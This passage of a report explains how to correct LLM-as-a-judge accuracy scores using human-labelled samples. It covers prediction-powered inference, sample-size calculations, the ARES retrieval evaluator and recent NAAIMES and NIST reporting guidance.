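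In practice, the developer has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from a sample of answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty that results. If the evaluator scores $n$ answers, and the labelled sample contains $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{(a-b)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1}\right]$$

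Scoring more answers reduces only the first term in the brackets. The other two depend on the number of human labels, and dividing by $(a-b)^2$ makes the result very uncertain if the evaluator is poor.

#### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), usually makes better use of the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. With a verdict $v$ of 1 or 0 for each answer, a human label $z$ for $L$ of the answers, and $U$ answers without labels, the estimate is

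$$\hat p=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}v_i+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}(z_j-\lambda v_j)$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is the evaluator's average score on the unlabelled answers plus the average human score minus the evaluator's average score on the labelled ones. If the evaluator accepts 67.7% of the unlabelled answers and 70% of the labelled ones, and people accept 60% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 67.7 + (60 − 70) = 57.7%. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator is biased, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample.

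The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the evaluator. At 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. A refined version called PPI++ sets the weight to give the narrowest interval, so a useless evaluator does little to worsen the estimate.

#### A worked sample size

Suppose the evaluator from the example scores 2,000 of the stronger system's answers, and people label a random sample of 200 of them. The table shows the expected estimates and their 95% margins of error, calculated from the formulas above and the standard ones for PPI and simple proportions.

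| Method | Estimate | Margin with 200 labels | Labels needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 67.7% | ±2.0 (excluding bias) | Impossible |
| Human labels only | 58% | ±6.8 | About 375 |
| Correction using $a$ and $b$ | 58% | ±7.9 | About 700 |
| PPI with the best weight | 58% | ±5.2 | About 220 |

The raw score has the narrowest margin, but it is almost 10 points too high. The correction using $a$ and $b$ is less precise than ignoring the evaluator and averaging the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone.

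PPI does better because it also uses the share of correct answers in the labelled sample. Its gain depends on $\rho$, the correlation between verdicts and human labels. If $N$ is the total number of answers and $L$ of them have labels, then Arawjo gives the number of ordinary labels that would be equally informative as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{L}{N}\right)}$$

In this example $\rho^2$ is 0.47, so 200 labels are worth about 350. With the error rates of the frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tested and the same base rate of 58%, $\rho^2$ would be 0.34, and 200 labels would be worth about 290. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, because it would add almost nothing to the human labels.

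#### Reusing old labels

Labelling a new sample for every version of a system is expensive, so developers may want to reuse an old labelled sample. PPI can then give a wrong estimate if the base rate has changed. Suppose the stronger system improves from 58% to 80% correct while the evaluator's error rates stay the same, which gives a raw score of 82%. Subtracting the old gap of 9.7 points gives 72.3%, which is too low. The correction using $a$ and $b$ gives exactly 80%.

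That advantage disappears if the new version's errors are more convincing. If $b$ has risen to 0.60, the raw score will be 88%, and using the old $b$ of 0.30 will wrongly adjust it to 89%. In Fiedler's biology test, a correction that used one set of labels for both models changed the raw gaps of −12.7 and −11.5 points to −33.0 and −21.8, even further from the true +4.8. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave gaps of +14.9 and +13.7 points, which had the right sign but were too large. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, it is better to make a weaker claim than to look for a better formula.

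Before sharing labels between systems, a developer could check whether $a$ and $b$ differ between them, but a small sample won't give precise enough estimates. With 200 labels and 58% of answers correct, $b$ is estimated from only 84 wrong answers, so an estimate of 0.30 has a margin of about ±10 points. That is much larger than the three-point increase that reversed the order of the two close systems earlier.

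### ARES, an early application

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied PPI to retrieval systems soon after RAGAS appeared. A language model first writes questions about the developer's documents, with right and wrong answers. ARES trains three small classifiers on this synthetic data, one for each quality that RAGAS scores (faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance). PPI then corrects the classifiers' average verdicts with at least 150 human-labelled examples.

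For the main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues made nine artificial systems for each dataset by mixing good and bad examples so that the true scores ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. With 300 labels, ARES ranked these systems more accurately than RAGAS did. Its Kendall correlation with the true order was on average 0.065 higher for passage relevance and 0.132 higher for answer relevance.

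This test was very unlikely to show a reversed ranking, because all nine systems drew on the same kinds of good and bad examples, and the classifiers' error rates should therefore have been nearly the same for each. That also explains why one set of 300 labels could serve all nine. A test on actual retrieval systems is more convincing. ARES's Kendall correlations in that test were 0.91 and 0.97, and its 95% intervals were 6 to 7 points wide.

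As with FActScore, ARES's averages can be accurate even when its individual verdicts aren't. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the human-labelled replies from a dialogue dataset were faithful, and the true figure was 45.8%, but its classifier was right about only 62.5% of the individual replies. The classifiers also failed to transfer to very different material. When classifiers trained on English questions were applied to other languages, the Kendall correlation fell to 0.33, and on computer code it fell to 0.28.

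### Recent guidance on reporting

Official guidance now recommends human validation but leaves most of the details to the evaluator. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises third-party evaluators to validate LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, report the uncertainty of results and keep the judge's logs. It suggests PPI as an option but gives no sample size or minimum accuracy for a judge.

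The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its own draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March and describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

Arawjo advises developers to choose the answers to label at random and to adjust the judge's prompt only on other data. If they edit the prompt until the judge agrees with the labelled sample, the sample will make the judge look better than it is. Labelling only the suspicious answers is also a mistake, since most PPI methods assume that earlier results did not influence which items people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods that relax this assumption.

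Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per system, which is enough for the statistics to work properly but not for a precise result. In the worked example, 30 labels would give a margin of error of about ±13 points.

A report should give the judge's exact version and prompt, how the developer chose the labelled answers, the correction method and the confidence interval. Fiedler adds the judge's rates of accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, separately for each system. Readers can use those rates to check whether a difference between two systems could come from the judge.

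### What each use requires

A correction fixes the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. In the worked example, 91% of the answers that the evaluator rejects are wrong, so it is good at finding answers for a person to review. But 19% of the answers it accepts are also wrong. If 95% of the system's answers were correct, only 42% of the rejected ones would be wrong, and the reviewer would spend most of their time on correct answers. Li and colleagues' company test had the opposite problem, because so few answers were correct that most of those RAGAS accepted were wrong.

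Comparing two systems takes more labels than estimating one system's average score. With PPI and 200 labels per system, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±7 points. Labelling both systems' answers to the same questions usually narrows the margin.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, people would have to check about 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors. Even then, any particular unchecked answer could be wrong.

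| Use | What has to hold | Validation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | The evaluator's error rates are similar for all the systems, or a correction accounts for the differences | Human labels for every system on the same randomly chosen questions; PPI for each system; a tie if the interval for the difference includes zero |
| Tracking one system | The error rates stay the same as the system changes | A fixed judge, prompt and evidence source; a fresh random sample of labels after each major change, and always after training on the score |
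| Flagging single answers | Enough of the flagged answers are wrong, and few wrong answers escape | Random samples of both flagged and accepted answers from real use, labelled for correctness, at the system's actual base rate |
| Certifying correctness | Accepted answers are almost never wrong | For a set of answers, about 300 error-free checks to support a limit of 1%; for one important answer, a qualified person who checks it against reliable evidence |
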